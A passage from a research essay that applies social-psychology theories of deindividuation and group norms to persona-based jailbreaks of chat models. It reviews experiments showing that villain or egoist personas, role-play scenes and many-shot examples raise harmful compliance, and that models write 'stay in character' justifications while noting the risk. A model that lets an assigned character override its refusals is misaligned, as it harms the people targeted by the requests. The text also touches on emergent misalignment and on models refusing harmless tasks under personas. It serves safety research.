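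After the discussion, each student privately wrote down the solution they thought best. Coders who did not know the conditions rated these answers on a five-point scale, with higher ratings for solutions that put efficiency first. The table gives the average ratings.

| Condition | After caring sentences | After efficiency sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 2.51 | 3.70 | +1.19 |
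| Identifiable | 3.75 | 2.98 | −0.77 |

The anonymous groups followed the norm they had read about, and the difference was statistically reliable. The students answered privately, so they were probably not just agreeing to avoid conflict. Anonymity had no detectable effect on private self-awareness, measured by questionnaire and by how often students referred to themselves, so there was no sign of the mental state that classical theory requires.

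SIDE predicts that the sentences should affect identifiable groups less, but these groups leaned the opposite way, towards efficiency after reading about care and towards care after reading about efficiency. This reversal was not statistically significant, but it accounts for about two-fifths of the gap between the two conditions (0.77 of 1.96), so the headline result somewhat overstates how much anonymity strengthened the norm.

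The second experiment tested whether the norm spread between people or affected only the students who read the sentences. In each of sixteen groups of four, two members unscrambled the efficiency sentences and two unscrambled neutral ones. Anonymous groups again proposed more efficiency-minded solutions, averaging 3.43 against 2.56 for identifiable groups. Members who had read neutral sentences also used more and more efficiency words as the discussion went on in the anonymous groups, but not in the identifiable ones. The students had apparently picked up the norm from one another, which is what influence means in SIDE.

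Scrambled sentences are a weaker cue than a persona prompt. The norms were also mild, and nobody had to do anything they thought wrong. The experiments show that anonymity can strengthen a norm that researchers chose beforehand, but they don't show whether it can strengthen one that participants would ordinarily reject.

### The record online

Huang and Li pooled 23 correlations between anonymity and conformity from 13 articles about online groups, with a total sample of 2,042. The average correlation was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.24. This supports SIDE, but the effect is small. Anonymity accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much people conformed (0.16 squared is about 0.026).

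The individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.76, and the highest came from the efficiency and caring experiments. Sampling error could explain only about a quarter of the variation, so the effect must depend on circumstances, two of which Huang and Li examined.

| Studies | Correlations | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members could not see one another's images | 13 | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
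| Members sat in separate rooms | 4 | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Members had no personal information about one another | 6 | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Members knew of a rival or outside group | 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| No outside group | 13 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

The larger effect when an outside group was present fits SIDE, because people more readily think of themselves as members of a group when there is another to compare it with, but the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal. The figure for personal information is harder to reconcile with SIDE. If conformity rises because people stop noticing individual differences, concealing everyone's hobbies, age and favourite films should raise it too, but on average it barely did. Huang and Li advise caution because there were so few studies of this kind. They also included only peer-reviewed articles in English, and journals tend to favour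 positive results, so the true average may be lower.

The effect of anonymity on conformity also depends on where the group's identity comes from. In *Individuality and Social Influence in Groups*, Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2005) distinguish groups whose identity is given from the start, so that members deduce norms from it, from groups that build an identity out of what individual members contribute. Huang and Li report that anonymity increased conformity in the first kind of group and reduced it in the second, perhaps because members of the second kind need to know who is who. A persona prompt resembles the first case because it supplies a ready-made category, such as gangster or librarian, from which the model can deduce norms.

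### Whether identification carries the effect

According to SIDE, anonymity makes people identify with the group, which makes them conform. Identification is called a mediator because anonymity affects conformity through it. Without good evidence for the mediator, SIDE might correctly predict how people behave but be wrong about why.

The evidence is mixed even within the experiments by Postmes and colleagues. In the first, anonymous students did not identify with their group reliably more than identifiable students did. The researchers suspected they had asked about identification at the wrong moment, so in the second experiment they asked students how much they had identified with the group during the discussion. This time anonymity did raise identification. Once the analysis took identification into account, the direct link between anonymity and efficiency-minded solutions shrank from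 a coefficient of 0.56 to a non-significant 0.22, as it should if identification mediates the effect. But there were only 16 groups, and the students answered after the discussion, so coming round to the group's opinion might have led some of them to report more identification.

Vilanova and colleagues describe two studies from outside the laboratory, one that found the mediator and one that did not. In the first, published in 2015, Chen and Wu surveyed teenage gamers in Singapore. Those who played more often with strangers cheated more, and involvement in gaming communities statistically explained part of the link. But this was a survey, and keen players may do more of all three. In the same year, Walther and colleagues reported on online study groups that brought together religious Jews, secular Jews and Arabs in Israel for an academic year. Prejudice fell, as SIDE's supporters had hoped,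 but how strongly students identified with their virtual group was not significantly associated with their final attitudes, so something else seems to have reduced the prejudice.

In *The InSIDE story*, Lea, Spears and colleagues found that visibility can also strengthen identification with a group. In one of their studies, women who could not see the other members of their discussion group categorised themselves more strongly as members. Another study found the opposite, and the researchers suspected that seeing the others on video had reminded participants that everyone was female. They followed this up with 38 groups, each with a man and a woman from Britain and a man and a woman from the Netherlands. Seeing one another made people more conscious of gender, which is visible. Anonymity made them more conscious of nationality, but only when they were discussing a topic related to gender.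 The researchers had expected this effect when the topic concerned nationality.

Lea and colleagues sensibly warn against assuming that anonymity always brings out the group. Their revision makes SIDE harder to test, because anonymity may strengthen or weaken a group's influence depending on which identity people have in mind. As with Zimbardo's soldiers, researchers need an independent measure of people's mental states. Researchers who study chat models have an advantage because they can look for a character in a model's activations while it answers, instead of relying on a questionnaire afterwards.

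### The dispute with Baumeister

Eighteen years after the meta-analysis, not everyone accepted that group norms had replaced deindividuation. In *Are groups more or less than the sum of their members?*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Baumeister, Ainsworth and Vohs (2016) asked why groups sometimes achieve more than their members could separately and sometimes less. They argued that groups do better when members keep distinct identities. In their reply to other researchers' commentaries, *Differentiating selves facilitates group outcomes* (2016), they explained that members are differentiated when they contribute their own skills, knowledge or opinions, rather than being treated as interchangeable.

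This is a revised, milder version of the classical theory. Baumeister and colleagues think anonymity can do both harm and good. It lets selfish or lazy members hide in the group, but it also lets people think for themselves without pressure to conform. They fear the submerging of the individual, and in a later book chapter Baumeister again attributes the bad side of groups to this submerging.

Reicher, Spears and Postmes, three of SIDE's main developers, replied with Anna Kende in *Disputing deindividuation* (2016). They argue that a strong social identity makes people follow the group's norms, and deny that it makes them unaccountable or badly behaved. On this view, the remedy for a group that behaves badly is to change its norms, not to treat its members as individuals.

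The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Ten housemates can leave the dishes unwashed for a week because each expects someone else to do them, even if none of them thinks dirty dishes are fine. Individual responsibility is a good remedy for that. SIDE could explain it only by supposing that the house had a norm of idleness, another norm inferred after the fact. SIDE has the better record on active harms such as cruelty and violence, because the same conditions that increased aggression in some experiments reduced it in others. Harmful compliance is closer to these active harms, since the model has to produce a detailed answer rather than merely fail to act.

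### The persona selection model

A chat model playing a gangster has no fellow gangsters to identify with, so SIDE does not apply to it directly. The norm-salience view depends only on the more basic idea that conduct follows from the salient identity. For chat models, the most developed account of this kind is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. They say that the idea is not original to them and that they aimed to name it, assemble the evidence and work out its implications.

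On their account, post-training works like evidence about the assistant, one of the many personas a model can simulate after pre-training. Each training example pairs an input with an approved answer, and raises the weight of every hypothesis about the assistant that would have predicted that answer. Post-training still leaves a range of possible assistants, which the prompt narrows further. One can predict what the model will do by asking what the assistant would do, given everything the model has learnt about it.

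The probability of a persona given some context is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the context if that persona were speaking. Suppose that training has left the library's chat model with a 99% probability on a discreet assistant and 1% on an indiscreet one, so the odds of indiscretion are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the prompt contains earlier exchanges in which the assistant gives away the ending of a novel, and that each is ten times as likely to come from the indiscreet assistant as from the discreet one. After two exchanges the odds are about even, at 100 to 99. After four they are 10,000 to 99, which puts the probability of the indiscreet assistant at 99%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a prompt could overturn a strong habit without damaging anything in the model.

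Marks and colleagues apply this view to many-shot jailbreaks, which fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything, so the model stays in character throughout but is wrong about what the character is like.

They do not discuss persona attacks by name. Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a summary of research by Lu and colleagues, discusses them and attributes them to prompts that get a model to adopt a persona willing to comply. The persona selection model can easily accommodate this. On this account, the default persona is itself a role, so the indiscreet bookseller does not hide the model's true self. The new character's norms replace the default persona's, and the model stops refusing if that character would not refuse.

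### Evidence that norms come with a character

The best evidence in the post for this kind of substitution is a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of anyone answering in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A name in the prompt was enough to bring out a rule that the model had learned only from descriptions of the character, which is very close to how a persona works on the norm-salience view.

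Other experiments suggest that a model given one trait also takes on related ones. A model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 American states. Researchers also trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. In emergent misalignment, models trained to write insecure code also express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that the training makes a malicious or subversive assistant more probable, and that such an assistant would behave badly in other ways too. The broader change does not occur when the user explicitly asks for insecure code during training, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of bad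 character.

One reader of the post objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Most people who write insecure code are careless but well-meaning, so the theory would also have fitted a model that learnt to write such code and stayed friendly. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks and colleagues replied that the training examples look worse than carelessness. They estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert, without being asked, a command that gives every user full access to a file. The reader disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names were hard to explain away. SIDE faced the same complaint about norms inferred afterwards, and the same remedy applies. Researchers have to specify a character's norms before they see what the model does.

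*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that selecting a dark character does not fully explain emergent misalignment. Most of the models trained on insecure code gave broadly high and poorly differentiated response profiles, which none of the dark characters in the study reproduced. The paper suggests that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Such a model is something like Le Bon's crowd member, whose own personality fades. The two processes can occur together, and because the damage comes from training, a prompt alone need not cause it.

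Most of this evidence also concerns training, whereas a persona attack changes only the prompt. Marks and colleagues connect the two through persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track traits such as evil or sycophancy. Training data, instructions and examples in a prompt can all move a model along the same vectors, which suggests that prompting and training select characters by similar means. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks matching an evil persona strongly activated the corresponding vector, but the models had already been trained to be evil. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used persona prompts chosen because they measurably shifted a model's preferences among tasks away from those of the default persona.

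### How much the persona selection model explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that their account captures an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure how complete it is, or whether it will stay accurate as developers put more effort into post-training. That effort grew substantially during 2025, and although they had not noticed the account becoming less accurate that year, they think it could.

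Some jailbreaks fit the norm-salience view badly. Researchers can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests, and the model seems unlikely to take gibberish as a sign of an obliging character. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit bugs in the model, so that it still simulates the assistant but does it badly. They compare this to getting a story's author drunk, which changes how the character behaves. Alcohol loosens inhibitions, so their account leaves room for failures that don't involve new norms. If a long, elaborate persona prompt worked partly in this way, the character's values would matter less than the norm-salience view implies.

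The story may influence the model separately from the character. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model simulates a whole narrative, in which a helpful assistant might become corrupted because that happens in such plots. Similarly, on the bookseller's last evening in the shop, even a scrupulous bookseller might reveal secrets because readers expect them to come out in that kind of scene. The model would then be following a convention of fiction rather than one of the character's norms, and neither view of persona attacks easily accounts for that.

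Marks and colleagues also report behaviour that does not seem to belong to any one character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. One result would lead to a task the model liked and the other to a task it strongly disliked. Although the passage was in the user's voice, not the assistant's, the model gave the result that suited the assistant 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model mostly stayed near 50%. In another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant, and the model changed the subject every time.

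One possible explanation is that the assistant's values leak into every character the model writes. Another is that post-training may have added something like a content filter, which applies to all text regardless of who is speaking. Marks and colleagues mention that post-training could add such a filter, and they note that the few internal features that appear only after post-training often relate to refusal. A model with this kind of filter would refuse the most dangerous requests whatever character it was playing. To get an answer, an attack would have to weaken the filter as well as select a new character, and weakening the filter would be a loss of restraint in the original sense.

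## Where the two views predict different results

Both views can explain why a model that plays a gangster helps with extortion. They disagree about other characters, and a simple formula shows where:

probability of refusal = sigmoid(g·h + s·n − b)

Here h is the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, and g is the weight given to that estimate. The persona's attitude to the act is n, which is positive if the character would object and negative if they would approve. The persona's salience, s, sets how much that attitude counts. The pull to obey the user is b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the total x into a probability of refusal. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and higher totals make refusal more likely.

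Suppose that h = 4 and b = 2. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

| Case | g | s | n | Total | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1 | 0 | none | 2 | 0.88 |
| Restraint removal, any character | 0.25 | 0 | any | −1 | 0.27 |
| Norm salience, villain | 0.25 | 0.75 | −4 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Norm salience, paragon of virtue | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

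If a persona only removes restraints, the model gives less weight to its judgement that a request is harmful, and nothing replaces that judgement. A model playing a villain should then refuse as often as one playing a virtuous character. If the persona makes other norms salient, the model instead gives more weight to the character's own attitude, so it should refuse less often when playing the villain.

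### Why a villain is not enough

Both views predict that a villain persona will lower refusal. We can't use the size of the drop to tell which view is right, because nobody knows the true input values. If playing any role also raised the pull to obey from 2 to 5, perhaps because the prompt requires the model to stay in character, the restraint-removal view would also predict a refusal rate of 0.02.

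Lu and colleagues reported high success rates with persona prompts from a dataset that matches each of 44 categories of harm with characters who are likely to help with it. The dataset offers no comparison with characters who would object, which limits what we can learn from those rates. The character may also account for only part of the effect. When Chowdhury and colleagues added a persona to prompts that already had a scenario and response instructions, harmful compliance rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points.

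Comparing a villain with a paragon is more informative, provided the model plays both about equally well, but it may not. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models portray characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, with the largest drop at the step to self-serving characters. So s in the formula may be lower for a villain. If s were 0.25 and g were 0.75, the villain would refuse half the time, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the character's norms hardly mattered.

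Researchers therefore need to check how well the model has taken up each role, using questions unrelated to harm. If the questions involved harm, a refusal would count both as the result and as evidence that the model was playing the role poorly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an internal feature that is more active on persona attacks than on other jailbreaks. This feature might serve as a rough measure of salience, though it would not show what the character approves of.

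### A virtuous persona

If every role loosens restraint, a virtuous role should also make the model refuse less often. On the norm-salience view, a virtuous role can raise refusal, but only if the character objects to the act more strongly than the default persona does. The paragon in the table refuses more often than the default persona because its objection is stronger (n = 6, against h = 4). A decent but easy-going character with n = 2 would refuse with a probability of 0.62, well below the default persona's 0.88, even though the model was following that character's norms.

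A fall in refusal under a virtuous persona is thus weak evidence against norm salience. Comparing several characters is more useful, since the strict restraint-removal view predicts that refusal will not rise with n. The comparison also needs requests that the model does not already refuse nearly every time. In Zhong and Li's study, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly every harmful request without a persona, so a virtuous persona could not have raised refusal much.

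*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports a test in which refusals had room to increase, because the jailbreak prompts often worked. Giving the model a "Safety Monitor" persona increased refusals on all three safety benchmarks, including a rise from 53.2% to 70.9% on one of them. This rules out the claim that every persona makes a model easier to jailbreak. It is weaker evidence for norm salience, because a safety monitor's job is to refuse dangerous requests, so the prompt is close to an instruction to refuse. A district nurse or village priest persona would be a better test, as long as its description didn't mention refusing.

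### A name without traits

A prompt that tells the model only that its name is Edith gives it another identity but almost no norms. If leaving the default persona loosens restraint, the probability of refusal should fall, perhaps as far as 0.27. On the norm-salience view, it should change little, because the prompt adds almost no norms for the weight to move to. With s = 0.1, g = 0.9 and n = 0, the probability of refusal is 0.83, compared with 0.88 without a persona.

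Names carry associations. Edith suggests an elderly woman, for example, so researchers would need to try many names. A defender of the restraint-removal view could also object that a name alone leaves the assistant persona in place. The Assistant Axis offers a way to check how far the name has moved the model from that persona. If the model has hardly moved, the test provides little evidence about either view.

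Bose (2026) came fairly close to this test in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which reports asking gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to divide points between two groups, as in classic experiments on favouritism. In one version, the model refused in 23.8% of 160 trials without a persona. Refusals fell to 2.5% when a single sentence described the model as warm and cooperative, and to 1.9% when it described the model as sceptical and independent-minded. In three other versions, the model refused in 10.0% to 19.4% of trials without a persona and in at most 4.4% with one.

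Opposite characters had nearly the same effect, as the restraint-removal view predicts. However, sharing out points is harmless, and neither description gives the character a reason to object, so n might be close to 0 for both. The norm-salience view could then predict the same fall, if each sentence made its character salient enough to displace the default persona's caution. Bose points out that testing a bare name would help to show whether any identity has this effect or only these two, and that nobody has yet run this control on the task.

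Evidence from other personas is mixed. According to *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), assigning a persona generally reduced refusal in Qwen and Ernie, but the effect was weaker in Hunyuan. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas that specified a gender, race, religion or disability but no values, and counted how often the models refused harmless classification tasks. Some personas increased these false refusals in some models, but personas mattered less in more capable models. These results are hard to reconcile with a theory that any role loosens restraint, although the capable models may have had few false refusals for a persona to reduce.

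### Evaluations inside the model

Refusal rates depend only on the total, so they cannot show which term has changed. A model refuses with a probability of 0.27 whether it represents the full harm (h = 4) but gives it little weight (g = 0.25), or represents very little of the harm (h = 1) but gives it full weight (g = 1). Researchers have to look at activations to distinguish the two cases.

If persona jailbreaks remove restraints, the model should still judge harmful acts to be harmful. That result would also be consistent with norm salience, because a gangster knows that extortion hurts people. On the norm-salience view, the model's evaluation of the act should change, meaning whether its activations mark the act as something to favour or to avoid. A probe for preferences can therefore distinguish the two views better than a probe for harm.

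*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained a preference probe on models' choices between tasks under their default persona. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the default persona. An evil persona reversed this order when the researchers read the probe at the end of an answer they had supplied, but only narrowed the gap when they read it at the end of the user's message. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the evil persona narrowed the gap at both points without reversing the order.

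A reversed gap fits the norm-salience view, because weakening the model's restraints alone could close the gap but not reverse it. A narrower gap fits either view. The study also tested Aura, an introspective AI character with no taste for harm, and this persona narrowed the gap in every case without reversing it. Aura has many traits, so the result doesn't show what a name alone would do, but it suggests that a character can weaken the default persona's evaluations without having opposite ones.

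### Mixed accounts

Both terms may well change at once. Suppose a persona cuts g from 1 to 0.25, but the character's attitude takes up only a third of the lost weight, so that s = 0.25. The villain then refuses with probability 0.12 and the paragon with probability 0.62. Every character lowers refusal, but the villain lowers it most. This is the milder form of the restraint-removal view, and a researcher who tested only a villain and a paragon could easily mistake it for pure norm salience.

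An experiment can estimate the two effects separately if it also tests the model without a persona and with a character who has no view of the act. In this example, the probability of refusal falls from 0.88 without a persona to 0.27 with the neutral character. That fall measures the loss of restraint, and the difference between the villain's and the paragon's refusal probabilities measures the influence of norms.

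Zhong and Li propose a different mixture of the two views, in which a compliant persona leaves the model able to compute a refusal but stops it from expressing one. On this account, the character's disposition matters, as the norm-salience view holds, but because it disables a restraint.

The pull to obey can change too. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that at the start of a conversation, models with personas followed more harmful requests than models without them, but also refused more harmless ones. A loss of restraint alone cannot explain the extra refusals, because h is 0 for a harmless request and the formula gives 0.12 whatever the value of g. But if the persona cuts g to 0.25 and also weakens b from 2 to 1, refusal of the harmful request falls from 0.88 to 0.50 and refusal of the harmless one rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the model's refusals separate the two less well. Alternatively,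 some characters may decline harmless tasks because the tasks don't suit them, which would be an effect of norms.

As the conversations went on, the models with personas refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like the models without personas. Testing only the opening exchange may therefore make a persona's effect seem longer-lasting than it is.

### How far results from people carry over

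A persona prompt tells a chat model who to be, so it resembles the scrambled sentences that Postmes and colleagues used to prime a norm more closely than it resembles Zimbardo's hoods, since the model has no crowd around it and no face to hide. Even the nurses' uniforms in Johnson and Downing's costume experiment are an imperfect parallel, because that experiment's striking result concerned anonymity.

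Researchers can add anonymity to a prompt only by describing it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote at an imaginary meeting on whether to display an apple or a banana. They gave each model a preference, then told it that other people at the meeting preferred the other fruit. One sentence in the prompt described the ballot as either secret or named. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 did not, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review.

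People also conform more when others can judge them, so the result resembles the strategic side of SIDE, although no one was actually watching in either condition. The result does not test the cognitive side, which predicts that anonymity increases conformity, because the prompt gave the participants little shared identity to make salient.

Group labels affect models in roughly the same direction as they affect people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) asked 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The table shows their results beside those of a 1990 experiment on people, which they use for comparison.

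| Source of the wrong answer | Models that conformed | People who conformed |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 32% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 58% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8% |

Even arbitrary labels, such as Group Blue and Group Green, changed how often models conformed, so an identity can affect behaviour without a description of its norms. But sharing a group had a much smaller effect than it does in people, and most of the group effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

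Models also differ from people in how they respond when one peer dissents. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues added a correct ally from the majority's own group, the models' conformity barely changed. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. A model can thus reproduce one human pattern without another that usually accompanies it, which suggests that different processes may produce conformity in models and people.

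Models have probably also learnt from descriptions of the classic experiments. When Bose presented Asch's line-judging task as routine, gpt-oss-120B followed the wrong majority in none of 120 trials. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it followed the majority in 83.3% of trials. Two Llama models rarely conformed under either prompt. The name may have led gpt-oss-120B to reproduce the expected result, or it may have worked as an instruction to conform. In both cases, it would be easy to mistake the 83.3% for a human-like response to social pressure.

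A costume experiment with a chat model would have the same problem, because a model that behaved kindly as a nurse might be following a nurse's norms or reproducing a famous finding about nurses' uniforms. Results from people can therefore suggest what to test in models, but they cannot confirm either view of persona attacks. To do that, researchers need unfamiliar characters and tasks, and prompts that do not reveal which experiment they are copying.

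## Whether the persona's morals decide how the model behaves

Researchers can tell the two views apart by giving a model similar harmful requests under characters who range from saintly to vicious. Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Knowing-but-Doing*, using a benchmark called MD-Trace. The strict restraint-removal view predicts that the choice of character will make no difference.

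### Paragons and villains

MD-Trace has 80 fictional characters, 20 at each of four moral levels. Moral paragons such as Superman and Hermione Granger act for the good of others. Flawed-but-good characters such as Sherlock Holmes mean well but have serious faults. Egoists such as Han Solo put themselves first but do not necessarily wish anyone harm. Villains such as Voldemort and the Joker intend harm. The characters and levels come from the dataset behind *Too Good to be Bad*, which found that models portray immoral characters less faithfully.

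Qin and colleagues matched each character with five harmful requests from a pool of 60, making 400 cases. The requests already used persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority, so most of the models often complied even without a persona. Adding a persona could therefore lower the success rate as well as raise it. Eight models answered the requests without a persona, then with the character added, and then with the request also rewritten as a scene in the character's world. Another model judged whether each answer complied, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 200.

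The table shows attack success rates without a persona and with only the character added.

| Model | No persona | Paragon | Flawed but good | Egoist | Villain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 57.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-8b | 48.7% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46.1% | 14.1% | 21.0% | 69.7% | 74.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.6% | 22.0% | 41.0% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
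| Doubao-1.5-pro (role-play version) | 61.8% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.9% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Paragon personas lowered attack success in all eight models, including by 18 percentage points in Qwen3-32b and 32 in DeepSeek-v3.2. Villain personas raised it by 32 points in Qwen3-32b and 29 in DeepSeek-v3.2. These results contradict the strict restraint-removal view. The drop under paragons is also hard to reconcile with the milder view that every role loosens restraint at least a little.

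However, the judge recorded only whether an answer complied. If Superman ignored the request and gave a speech about justice, that counted as a failed attack, just as a refusal did, though it is much weaker evidence of restraint.

The results for villains also vary more than those two models suggest. Villains raised attack success in five models but not in the other three. GPT-OSS-20B and CoSER-8B rarely complied under any character, so their results are little help here. Llama-3.1-70B is the exception, because it complied less often as a villain than with no persona. Neither view predicts this. This is a guess, but its safety training may have included so many openly evil characters that the model treats one as a warning sign.

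Rewriting the request as a scene cut attack success under paragons in Qwen3-32b by another 24 points, to 16%. But in CoSER-8B, a model specialised for role-play, it raised success at every moral level, from 2% to 12% for paragons and from 3% to 40% for villains. In these scenes, CoSER-8B complied more often even as a paragon than it did without a persona, which suggests that fiction itself loosens this model's restraint. The experiment had no scenes without a character, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the scene from that of the character.

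### The step to self-interest

Attack success rose much more between flawed-but-good characters and egoists than between egoists and villains. With the scenes included, the rate in Qwen3-32b rose from 27.0% for flawed-but-good characters to 83.7% for egoists and 86.0% for villains. In DeepSeek-v3.2, it rose from 27.0% to 78.0% and then 83.8%.

A character like Han Solo doesn't need to be malicious to help with a harmful request, as long as he has no strong objection to helping. This is compatible with norm salience, but also with a loss of restraint. An egoist may have no particular view of the act, in which case the default persona's objection has weakened and nothing has replaced it. The character's morals then matter mainly because a good character adds an objection of its own.

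The four levels are also unevenly spaced. In the test set of 800 characters in *Too Good to be Bad*, flawed-but-good characters have on average 2.6 positive traits, such as kindness, and 0.4 negative ones. Egoists have 0.4 positive traits and 2.6 negative ones, and villains have 0.2 and 4.7. Because the step to egoists removes most of a character's good traits at once, a jump in compliance there need not mean that models have a sharp moral threshold. Compliance rises little from egoists to villains, even though villains have nearly twice as many negative traits, but rates around 80% leave limited room to rise further.

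### Whether the villains got easier requests

Because Qin and colleagues chose requests to suit each character, the villains might have received ones that models answer more readily. The researchers checked this in Qwen3-32b. Without a persona, the model complied equally often with the paragons' and the villains' requests (60.0%). With the characters and scenes added, it complied with 16.0% of the paragons' requests and 86.9% of the villains'.

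They also swapped the two sets of requests.

| Character | Own requests | Other group's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 27.0% | 18.0% |
| Villains | 59.0% | 59.0% |

The gap clearly depended on the character rather than the request. But the villains' 59.0% is far below their 86.9% in the first check and almost the same as the 60.0% without a persona. Qin and colleagues advise against merging these checks with their main results. Taken at face value, the swap supports the claim that good characters make this model safer, but not the claim that villains make it more dangerous.

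### Moral disengagement

Qin and colleagues explain their results with a third account, drawn from the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. People usually avoid doing harm because it would violate their own standards. The theory describes how they can do harm anyway and still think well of themselves, by finding a justification. A manager who dumps waste in a river might tell himself that he is saving the town's jobs.

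Moral disengagement differs from both of the other views. A morally disengaged person consults his standards and finds an excuse to violate them, whereas a deindividuated person stops consulting them. On the norm-salience view, a model playing a villain needs no excuse, because it is following the villain's norms.

Qin and colleagues tested the account by examining reasoning traces, which some models write out before they answer. They adapted Bandura's eight mechanisms to models and had a judge look for each one. The last column of the table shows the results for Qwen3-32b playing villains in scenes.

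| Mechanism | In people | Adapted to models | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a higher purpose | Complying is being true to the character | 92% |
| Euphemistic labelling | Mild words disguise the harm | This is creative writing or a thought experiment | 5% |
| Advantageous comparison | Others have done worse | Rarely applies | 0% |
| Displacement of responsibility | An authority ordered it | The prompt or scenario calls for it | 0% |
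| Diffusion of responsibility | The whole group did it | The model only provides information | 0% |
| Disregard of consequences | The harm is slight | Nobody is harmed in a story | 6% |
| Dehumanisation | The victims are not fully human | A cold or cynical tone trivialises the harm | 5% |
| Attribution of blame | The victims deserved it | Rarely applies | 1% |

The traces often noted the risk as well. In Qwen3-32b, 66% of traces noted it and 86% of answers complied, so at least 52% of cases must have done both. Qin and colleagues call this pattern "Knowing-but-Doing". The same calculation gives at least 47% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8b.

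These figures show that the pattern is common, but they don't fit the paper's claim that in 92% of successful villain attacks the model identified the harm and then gave a justification. If the rates cover the same cases, Qwen3-32b noted the risk in at most 77% of the successful attacks on it (66 out of 86).

A bigger problem is that the adapted definition of moral justification doesn't require a good cause. Bandura's manager believes he is serving one, but a model meets the definition if it reasons that it must comply to stay faithful to the character. A model that followed a villain's norms would write much the same thing, and so would one whose instruction to play the role outweighed its training to refuse. The 92% therefore fits the norm-salience view at least as well as moral disengagement. The other mechanisms, several of which are closer to Bandura's idea of an excuse, hardly appeared.

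### How far reasoning traces show causes

The traces contain information about the model's decision whether to comply, although they might be a poor guide to why it complied. When Qin and colleagues hid the final answers and asked a judge to predict from each trace whether the model would comply, the predictions matched the model's behaviour 93.5% of the time.

That does not show that the justification causes the compliance. Someone who has already decided to buy a car may still list its advantages, and a friend could easily guess the decision from the list. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept producing text that looked like deliberation. A more direct test would be to delete the justification from a trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still complies.

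Llama-3.1-70B wrote no reasoning in this study, but its attack success still rose by 41 points between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, compared with 57 points in Qwen3-32b. The jump therefore doesn't require a written justification, though Llama might do something equivalent internally. Qin and colleagues' defence, MD-Shield, reduces attack success by training a model to reject such justifications. More general safety training also reduces it, so this is only weak evidence that the justifications caused the attacks to succeed.

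### How much of the default persona survives

In *Too Good to be Bad*, models played villains less faithfully than heroes. If the parts are equally difficult, this suggests that a character's norms don't completely replace those of the default persona. The average score for fidelity to the character was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed-but-good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced scheming with crude aggression. In one scene, a cunning queen was supposed to charm her way into a rival's tower, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she gave away a valuable secret.

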